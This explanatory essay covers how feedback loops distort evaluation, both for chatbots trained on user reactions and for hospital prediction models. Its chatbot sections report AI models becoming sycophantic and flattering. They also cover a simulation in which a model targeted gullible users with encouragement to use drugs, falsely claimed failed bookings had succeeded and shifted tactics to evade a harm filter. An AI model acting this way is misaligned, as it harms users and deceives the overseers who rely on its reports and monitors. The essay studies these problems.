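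An A/B test that counted how many people followed the advice would therefore have picked the version with better well-being. A test based on the average score for feeling better would have found no clear difference, because the extra satisfaction appeared only when comparing people who followed the advice with those who didn't. The gain was also small. Even with personal details, people who discussed a problem had no higher well-being at the follow-up than those who discussed a hobby.

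The researchers also compared ratings people gave on the day of the conversation with whether they followed the advice. People who said they intended to follow the advice were more likely to do so, as were those who found it surprising. Ratings of how safe, concrete or valuable the advice was did not add to the prediction. Perceived value may still matter, since people probably intend to follow advice partly because they think it is worth following. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from conversations in which the chatbot flattered them more. These comparisons do not show how well same-day ratings predict later well-being.

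Ratings can rank two pieces of advice in the wrong order even if happy users tend to be better off. In this version of the sleep app, 1,000 people try each tip, and those who sleep better are more likely to give a thumbs-up. But because many people enjoy a warm bath whether or not it helps, and few enjoy a strict sleep schedule that has failed, the bath can get more thumbs-up even if the schedule helps more people.

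| | Warm bath | Strict schedule |
|---|---|---|
| People who slept better | 500 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up from people who slept better | 450 | 480 |
| Thumbs-up from everyone else | 300 | 80 |
| Total thumbs-up | 750 | 560 |

Suppose the engineers check whether a thumbs-up is a good sign of better sleep, and find that 71% of the people who gave one slept better, compared with 25% of those who didn't. A thumbs-up is clearly a good sign overall, and it is for each tip separately as well. But the warm bath is still rated well ahead of the strict schedule, which helped 100 more people. The engineers would discover the mistake only by comparing how many people slept better with each tip.

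## What happens when chatbots are trained on their users' reactions?

Unlike the researchers in those experiments, Meta and OpenAI have trained chatbots on users' reactions, and both companies have described what happened.

### From a thumbs-up to a training signal

A thumbs-up applies to one answer in one conversation, and a chatbot will rarely write exactly that answer again. Companies therefore train a reward model on many rated answers to predict the rating a new answer would get. The model outputs a score, such as the estimated probability of a thumbs-up.

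OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, called reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score usually combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal affects how the chatbot behaves.

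This process can turn users' modest preference for one piece of advice into a chatbot that almost always gives it. In the last sleep example, 75% of people gave the warm bath a thumbs-up and 56% gave one to the strict schedule, although the schedule helped more of them. Suppose a sleep chatbot recommends each half the time, and its reward model has learned those two rates. For each training prompt, the chatbot writes four answers and the engineers train it on the one with the highest score. That answer recommends the strict schedule only if all four do, which happens one time in 16. If the chatbot learns to imitate the top-scoring answers exactly, it will recommend the warm bath 94% of the time after one round and almost always after two. The next batch of ratings will then contain very little about the strict schedule.

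Real training is slower than this, because companies add other reward signals and penalise large departures from the original chatbot.

Companies often use the same reactions to help decide whether to release a new version. A company can use the reward model to screen candidate versions, then count thumbs-up ratings in an A/B test. A chatbot that has learned to get thumbs-up ratings without helping people will pass both checks.

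### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. When the share of hearts on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis adjusted for a few other factors, such as how many prompts people sent on the first day, but people who already liked the chatbot may simply have given more hearts and stayed longer.

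The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. On 5,000 later conversations, it scored an answer with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

They then checked whether the reward model could predict the results of past A/B tests. They had it score answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to collect hearts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often live users gave hearts. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use the score to block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They warn that the score used alone would mostly reward a positive tone.

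Finally, they trained three versions of a chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live messages that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
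| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues summarise this as an increase in hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but their figures show declines in both. The helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' choices between pairs of answers, fell from 1.53 to 1.28. On the scale such models normally use, this means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts.

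The most strongly trained version also said goodbye too often, with phrases such as "bye, sending love!" People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. This could matter more for advice, since a chatbot often has to ask questions to understand the problem.

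The farewells explain little of the 28% gain in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice as many hearts as other messages, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed throughout the answers. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation.

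### What do more hearts show?

Because Meta assigned users at random, the experiment is good evidence that training on hearts produced more hearts. The 95% interval is 19% to 37% for the larger gain and 1% to 19% for the smaller one. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but the same person may send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is greater and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

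The larger gain amounts to 280 extra hearts per million messages. It gives no direct evidence about the other 99.87% of messages, which got no heart. Hearts also can't replace a check on accuracy, because Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers.

The link between hearts and retention may also disappear after training. A heart could become a weaker sign of a good conversation once the chatbot has learned which phrases attract hearts. Retention results from the A/B test would settle this, but the researchers don't report any. They describe hearts as a practical substitute for satisfaction and don't claim to measure satisfaction itself.

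They argue for using hearts anyway because the usual alternative, the judgments of paid annotators, is also a substitute. Annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and may not share the goals, circumstances or values of the people who use the chatbot. A lower score from a model of annotators' choices therefore doesn't prove that users were worse off. Annotators also judge an answer soon after reading it, without finding out whether the advice worked.

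This is a reasonable argument for listening to users, but it doesn't justify everything in the table. When one user greeted the chatbot, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day, which is clearly a bad answer. Han and colleagues suggest that future training could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, instead of adding the two together.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

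OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

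The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed the chatbot's memory and how it used fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the chatbot sycophantic. In its early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift. In some cases, the memory feature made the problem worse.

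Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. In such tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how people use the chatbot. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

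The doubts came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the new version. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone and style, although nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions and launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were used in both the training and the A/B test, so the update would probably have done well in the test whether its advice was better or merely more flattering. The testers' impressions came from outside that feedback loop, but they were harder to weigh because they were vague and not quantified.

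OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline and live tests, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and explain updates and their known limitations more openly.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than Meta's experiment about the effect of training on reactions, because OpenAI published no measurements and changed several things at once. It is better evidence about how reliable A/B tests are, since OpenAI relied on a favourable test result and had to withdraw the product within days.

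### When only a few users reward harmful answers

The GPT-4o problem was noticeable partly because so many people saw it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already simulated a version that would be harder to spot. They trained a small Llama 3 model on feedback from users simulated by other language models. The simulated users discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings, sought advice about risky choices or raised political questions.

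The feedback rewarded some harmful answers, and the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds of training. For example, it encouraged people to use drugs and said that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then divided the users who discussed personal problems into two groups. One group gave positive feedback when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, and the other didn't. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. These users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result didn't rely on that particular clue.

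Harmful encouragement could look like an improvement in an A/B test. Suppose it raises the thumbs-up rate from 20% to 90% among 2% of users and changes nothing for the rest. The overall rate would rise by 1.4 percentage points, and someone reading a random sample of conversations would find the problem in only one out of 50.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, the trained chatbot scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

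Another remedy was to remove conversations that a separate model judged harmful. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about failed bookings to trying to talk people out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot can learn more targeted tricks from users than from paid annotators, which bears on Meta's argument. A chatbot normally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, but users reveal a great deal about themselves while asking for advice, which lets it learn what works on each kind of person.

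The simulation shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but it doesn't show how many real users would do so. The researchers wrote the rules for the feedback, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real people give feedback like this.

### How ratings change after people act

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for ones that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. Examples include Claude confirming a user's theory that they are being followed, declaring a partner "toxic", and writing a message for the user to send to an ex.

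An AI classifier rated 1.5 million conversations for their potential to lead people to false beliefs, judgments that aren't their own, or actions against their values. According to Anthropic, that potential was severe in about one in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, one in 2,100 for judgments, and one in 6,000 for actions. It was milder in between one in 50 and one in 70 for each kind.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

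In the rare conversations that showed signs of actual harm, people who had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgments gave lower ratings than average. Some had sent messages Claude drafted, then returned to say they had instantly regretted it. But people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average.

The researchers often used expressions of regret to identify cases where people had acted on the advice, which helps explain the low ratings in those cases. The ratings don't show how often people who follow such advice regret it. The high ratings from people with false beliefs may be a more serious problem for an operator. An operator could catch regret by asking for ratings a month later, but people who still believed something false would have no reason to change theirs.

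The ratings have other weaknesses. People choose whether to rate, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. The same pattern appeared within every subject, so the high ratings can't be explained by people being more generous in conversations about relationships.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best from increasingly large samples. Picking from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The reward model therefore didn't favor such answers, as users appeared to, but it didn't select against them either. The classifier that labelled the answers was inconsistent,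 so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Among the rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether Claude changed, its users changed, or different people started giving ratings. They note that a new model can affect who uses a chatbot and who rates it, which Pagan and colleagues call a sampling loop.

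Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer an optional mode that they train and judge on long-term well-being, using outcomes measured later, such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. They acknowledge that these outcomes are rare in the data, noisy and hard to trace to one answer, while reactions arrive immediately and in large numbers. Users could choose whether the chatbot should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them, and Anderson and colleagues also want people to be able to overrule it. The proposal is untested, and a measure of regret would still miss people who never find out they were misled.

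### Leaderboards built from votes

A company could try to avoid a feedback loop with its own users by having outsiders vote on its chatbot. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. But voters still judge answers by reading them, and companies can use the results to decide what to release and use the data to train new models.

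*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million comparisons and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

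Arena replied that the uncertainty intervals for the identical models overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that picks its highest score benefits from that noise. Each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. If a company tested 27 identical models with that much noise and kept the best result, it would overstate the model's score by about 20 points on average.

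Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a larger gain from testing multiple versions, though they put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

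New votes remove the luck but not the preference for whatever voters like. Arena thinks it's good that private testing helps companies find their best models. This is fair if votes reflect how useful an answer is, and less so if they reflect charm. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response had ignored the incentive for companies to enter dozens of versions and publish only the winner's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared soon after Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place. According to the news story *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users didn't find the model that good, possibly because Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality".

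The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data. Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the activity on the site, while it understood the paper to claim 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because of how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues put fully open-source models at 8.9% and models with only their weights published at 29.7%, which together come close to Arena's figure. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data.

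To test how much such data helps, the researchers trained a small model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with prompts like those on the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would respond.

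Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

### Is sycophancy declining?

Sycophancy appears to be declining, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic wrote in early 2026 that it had decreased between generations of its models but hadn't disappeared. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, a listing of benchmark results, shows that it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users in early tests of OpenAI's GPT-5. According to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT disagree with people when it has good reason to.

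An outside audit of Google's models was less encouraging. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) sent 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or false agreement to eight versions of Gemini. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most sycophantic. The best model from the 2.0 generation averaged 1.43 and the best from the 3.0 generation averaged 1.42, while the generation in between did worse. Demands for praise drew the most sycophantic answers, averaging 3.27 when the models had no special instructions.

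A short instruction to put truth above agreement reduced that figure to 1.28 and lowered the average across all the prompts from 2.21 to 1.16. A longer instruction that made the model work through several steps before answering lowered the average only to 1.42. If this holds for other chatbots, operators may be able to remove much of the flattery without retraining.

Keough's comparison of model generations calls for caution, because the judge was the Gemini model with the lowest sycophancy score. A judge from another company mostly agreed with it and tended to give lower scores, which suggests that the Gemini judge wasn't generally lenient. The human check was weak, since the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other person from the same circle. The prompts were also designed to provoke bad answers, so the scores don't show how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy.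 The answers date from October 2025 to January 2026, and companies have since released newer models.

### Telling pressure from evidence

Training a chatbot to hold its ground can also make it ignore good objections. Suppose it recommends a strict sleep schedule and the user objects by asking, "Are you sure?" The question alone gives the chatbot no reason to change its advice, so giving in would be sycophantic. But if the user adds that they drive a lorry and can't risk being drowsy, repeating the same advice may be dangerous.

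In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often four small open-weight models gave in to pressure and how often they corrected mistakes when shown evidence. When a model answered correctly, the researchers suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. When it answered incorrectly, they gave it a note with evidence for the right answer. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after seeing evidence. The most stubborn model, Qwen3, gave up 17.1% and corrected 53.7%.

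The researchers then trained the models to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 gave up correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often after this training, but it also accepted corrections 53.7 points less often. On questions about lesser-known people and things, however, the same training made it give in 41.9 points less often and accept corrections 9.6 points more often.

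Across the four models and four sets of questions, the training made the model less likely to give in to pressure in 12 of 16 cases. In nine of those 12, the model became worse at accepting evidence on at least one of two measures, though sometimes only slightly. Training models to both resist pressure and accept evidence worked better, but in seven of the 16 cases the two abilities still didn't both improve. Ma and colleagues found that the two behaviours involve many of the same internal components, which may explain why it is hard to change one without affecting the other.

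The apparent source of the evidence also mattered. When the researchers presented the same note as the user's own opinion, all four models corrected fewer of their mistakes. Llama 3.1's correction rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9%. This is a particular concern for personal advice, where the user is often the only source of the facts that should change the answer.

The models had between three and eight billion parameters, and much larger ones may distinguish pressure from evidence more easily. The notes always supported the right answer, so a model that followed every note would also have scored well.

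## What happens when a medical prediction changes the outcome it predicted?

Hospitals can often check a prediction against a more objective measure than a rating, such as whether the patient fell ill. But doctors use predictions to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes who falls ill. If doctors respond to an accurate warning by treating the patient, and the patient stays well, the warning can look like a false alarm. A mistaken forecast of death can also appear correct if doctors withhold treatment because of it and the patient dies.

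### A warning that works can look useless

In an invented example, a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year. Of these, 100 have a 40% risk of a serious infection and 900 have a 10% risk, so 40 + 90 = 130 fall ill. The hospital trains a model on that year's records, and the model correctly flags the high-risk patients. The next year, doctors give the 100 flagged patients a treatment that cuts their risk to 10%. Now 10 + 90 = 100 patients fall ill, 30 fewer than the year before.

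An analyst who checks the model against the second year's records will find that 10% of flagged patients fell ill, the same rate as among other patients. The model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks ill patients above healthy ones, falls from 0.62 in the first year to 0.50 in the second, no better than guessing.

If the hospital retrains the model on the second year alone, the new version assigns everyone a 10% risk and flags nobody. In the third year, the number of patients who fall ill returns to 130. That year's records show the difference between the groups, so the next retraining restores the flags, and the cycle repeats.

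Adding each year's records to the earlier ones only delays the mistake. The high-risk group goes untreated only in the first year, so its average recorded risk after *n* years is 10% + 30%/*n*, which is 25% after two years and 15% after six. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 15%, the model stops flagging this group after the sixth year.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, simulate a similar sequence. Bad outcomes fall from about 50% to about 3% when doctors start using a model, then rise again after naive retraining. Their printed formula gives a fall to about 22%, so they may have used a steeper risk curve, but the pattern is the same.

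They also name three quantities a hospital would want to know. The deployment effect is how much using the model changes average outcomes, which in the infection example is 30 fewer illnesses per 1,000 patients. The retraining effect is how much replacing one version with the next changes them, which in the same example is 30 more illnesses per 1,000. Performative bias is the gap between the risk in the new records and the risk patients would have had without the model, which is 30 percentage points for the high-risk group.

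### Scores that settle and scores that swing

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, worked out what happens when a hospital keeps retraining in this way. They assume that a higher score leads doctors to do more and so lowers the patient's risk, that doctors respond the same way each time, and that every round starts with new patients. Under these assumptions, a higher score in one round produces a lower score in the next.

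Suppose a certain type of patient has a 40% risk without extra care, and each percentage point of the risk score prompts enough care to lower the risk by half a point. The first score is 40%, so the risk falls to 20%, which becomes the next score. Doctors then give less extra care, and the risk rises to 30%. After that score of 30%, the next scores are 25% and 27.5%, and they settle at about 26.7%. If each point of the score instead lowered the risk by a full point, the score would alternate between 40% and 0% forever.

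Liley and colleagues prove that whether the scores settle depends on how strongly the risk responds to changes near the one score that would reproduce itself. If raising the score by one point there lowers the risk by a point or more, the scores generally end up alternating between two values. If the risk falls by less, they can settle. The scores in the infection example alternate because a small change in the predicted risk can determine whether a patient is treated.

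A settled score correctly predicts the risk that remains after the care it prompts, but a hospital that relies on it can still give care to the wrong people. Suppose another patient has a 30% risk that no treatment can reduce. That patient's score stays at 30%, higher than the 26.7% score of the patient whom care is helping. If the hospital runs short of places and treats patients with the highest scores first, it will favour the patient it cannot help. Liley and colleagues use a counterexample to show that allocating care by settled scores doesn't always prevent as much illness as the available care could.

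Retraining can also hide the cause of a risk. In one illustration, doctors learn from a risk score that a drug makes emergency admissions more likely, so they take patients off it. Analysts then fit a new score to the original prescriptions and the later admissions. Many patients listed as taking the drug had stopped, so the new score underestimates its danger.

They also prove that a better method of fitting the model can make its measured performance worse once doctors act on the scores. A hospital might then reject an improved model because the old one seems more accurate.

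Alternatively, they consider keeping the old score and adding a new one for the risk that remains. In the infection example, doctors would go on treating the 100 patients the first model flags and use the second model to look for anyone else at risk. But this could require more and more treatment, and under some conditions the scores vary chaotically. The hospital could also model the treatments explicitly, or withhold scores for a random group of patients, who would lose any benefit from them. The analysis is theoretical and uses no patient data, so it doesn't show how often real hospitals fall into these cycles.

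### Fitting the data is different from getting good results

*Performative Prediction* gives a general way to describe what retraining achieves. It defines a model's performative risk as its average loss on the data that arise after people start using it:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* is drawn from *D*(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's settings, *Z* is one person's record, and the loss ℓ is a number that is higher for worse results. *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of records produced by using the model with those settings. In ordinary machine learning, this distribution does not depend on the model.

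A model is performatively stable if it generates data that no other model would fit better, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that model would generate.

An example about a biased coin, applied here to patients, shows the difference. Suppose half the patients have a good test result and half a bad one, and that without a forecast, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second recover. Each percentage point above 50% in a forecast encourages patients and raises their recovery rate by a fifth of a point, while each point below 50% discourages them and lowers it by the same amount.

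The stable model forecasts a 62.5% chance of recovery for patients with a good test result and 37.5% for those with a bad one, and exactly those shares recover. The model with the lowest average squared error forecasts 66.7% and 33.3%, while 63.3% and 36.7% recover. Its forecasts are further from the actual recovery rates, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 compared with 0.2344) because the more extreme forecasts make outcomes easier to predict, partly by making patients with a bad test result less likely to recover.

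If the loss measures only prediction error, a model can therefore be optimal by this definition without being good for patients. A hospital could choose a different loss, such as 1 for each patient who falls ill and 0 for each who doesn't. In the infection example, the model that flags high-risk patients would then have a performative risk of 0.10, and the retrained model that flags nobody would have 0.13.

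*Performative Prediction* also proves that repeated retraining quickly converges on a stable model if the loss meets certain mathematical conditions and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. The infection example falls outside these guarantees because a tiny change in a score near the threshold can move a patient's risk from 40% to 10%. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal and develop methods intended to reduce performative risk directly.

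### A forecast of death that comes true

In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two kinds of hospital model. A warning that a patient may soon be readmitted can prompt follow-up care that keeps them out of hospital, but a forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone whose chance is below 10%, so these patients go without it and die. After retraining, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival for such patients.

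That forecast is now correct for patients who don't receive ECMO, and further retraining won't change it. In the infection example, a year without treatment reveals the risk again, but withholding ECMO produces no evidence against the forecast. If ECMO improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's own records will not show it.

A model can have this problem before anyone uses it. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a 2026 study of patients with severe brain injuries and other neurological emergencies, warns that a model trained on hospital deaths may partly learn when doctors tended to withdraw life support. It would then treat those decisions as signs of how dangerous the illness was.

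### Better discrimination can accompany harm

AUC is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model's AUC can stay the same or rise after deployment even though using the model harms patients.

Their main example is radiotherapy given to relieve symptoms in patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to reduce overtreatment, so it reserves the therapy for patients whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people who would have benefited.

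In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survive six months. Without it, 20 of the first group and 60 of the second would survive. After the hospital adopts the model and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, the total number of survivors falls from 100 to 80. The model's AUC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the survival gap between the groups has widened.

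The infection example has the opposite result, with the AUC falling to 0.50 while 30 people avoid illness. To interpret a change in AUC, a hospital needs to know whom it treated before and whom it treats now. The table lists the possibilities van Amsterdam and colleagues derived.

| Treated before | Treated after deployment | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
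| Everyone | Only patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

The table assumes a simplified setting in which the model divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In a real hospital, the AUC could also fall because the model doesn't suit local patients.

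One disputed case is a commercial sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found an AUC of only 0.63, with the model flagging 33% of sepsis cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment might help explain poor results of this kind. But if the model could identify 70% of cases, and treatment after alerts alone lowered the measured figure to 33%, doctors would have had to prevent almost four in five of the cases it flagged.

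Calibration can mislead a hospital too. A model is calibrated if, for example, 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% fall ill. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, using it has made no difference to outcomes in their setting. Either doctors treated patients as before, or they changed only treatments that have no effect. If 40% of flagged patients in the infection example still fell ill in the second year, the model would be calibrated, but the treatment would have failed.

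This result applies to a single unchanged model. A retrained score could become calibrated after deployment and still be useful, just as the score of 26.7% was useful to the patient who received care because of it.

Balcarcel and colleagues recommend, where possible, models that predict what will happen under a specified treatment. In the infection example, such a model would give a high-risk patient two risk estimates, 40% without treatment and 10% with it, and both could remain correct after doctors acted. Ideally, researchers would build the model using randomised trials. If they use ordinary medical records, they must account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

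### When the AI helps to write the correct answer

In much of radiology, AI systems are judged against another person's reading of the same image. An AI suggestion can change the reading a radiologist records, even though the reading can't change whether the patient has cancer. Similarly, a displayed star rating can influence a user's own rating.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. They saw a suggested category beside each image, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

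The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly. The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

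A hospital that judged the AI against these readings could badly overestimate the AI's accuracy. The AI's suggestions were correct for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. When they were wrong, inexperienced radiologists also gave a wrong category about 80% of the time. If all of those errors were copied from the AI, the radiologists would have agreed with it about 80% of the time whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement would be almost useless for finding its errors. This is the worst case, since some radiologists may have chosen a different wrong category. A model retrained on such readings could learn its own mistakes as correct answers.

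The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary practice. Sánchez notes that the share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in real systems and that no patient depended on the readings. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they didn't compare the results with readings made without AI. The gap between about 80% and 20% therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones.

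*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made that comparison. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of ratings, compared with 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

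An AI can also influence a reading by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. If a hospital counted only the cancers its readers found, it would overlook many of the AI's misses. The researchers deliberately included more AI errors than readers would normally encounter.

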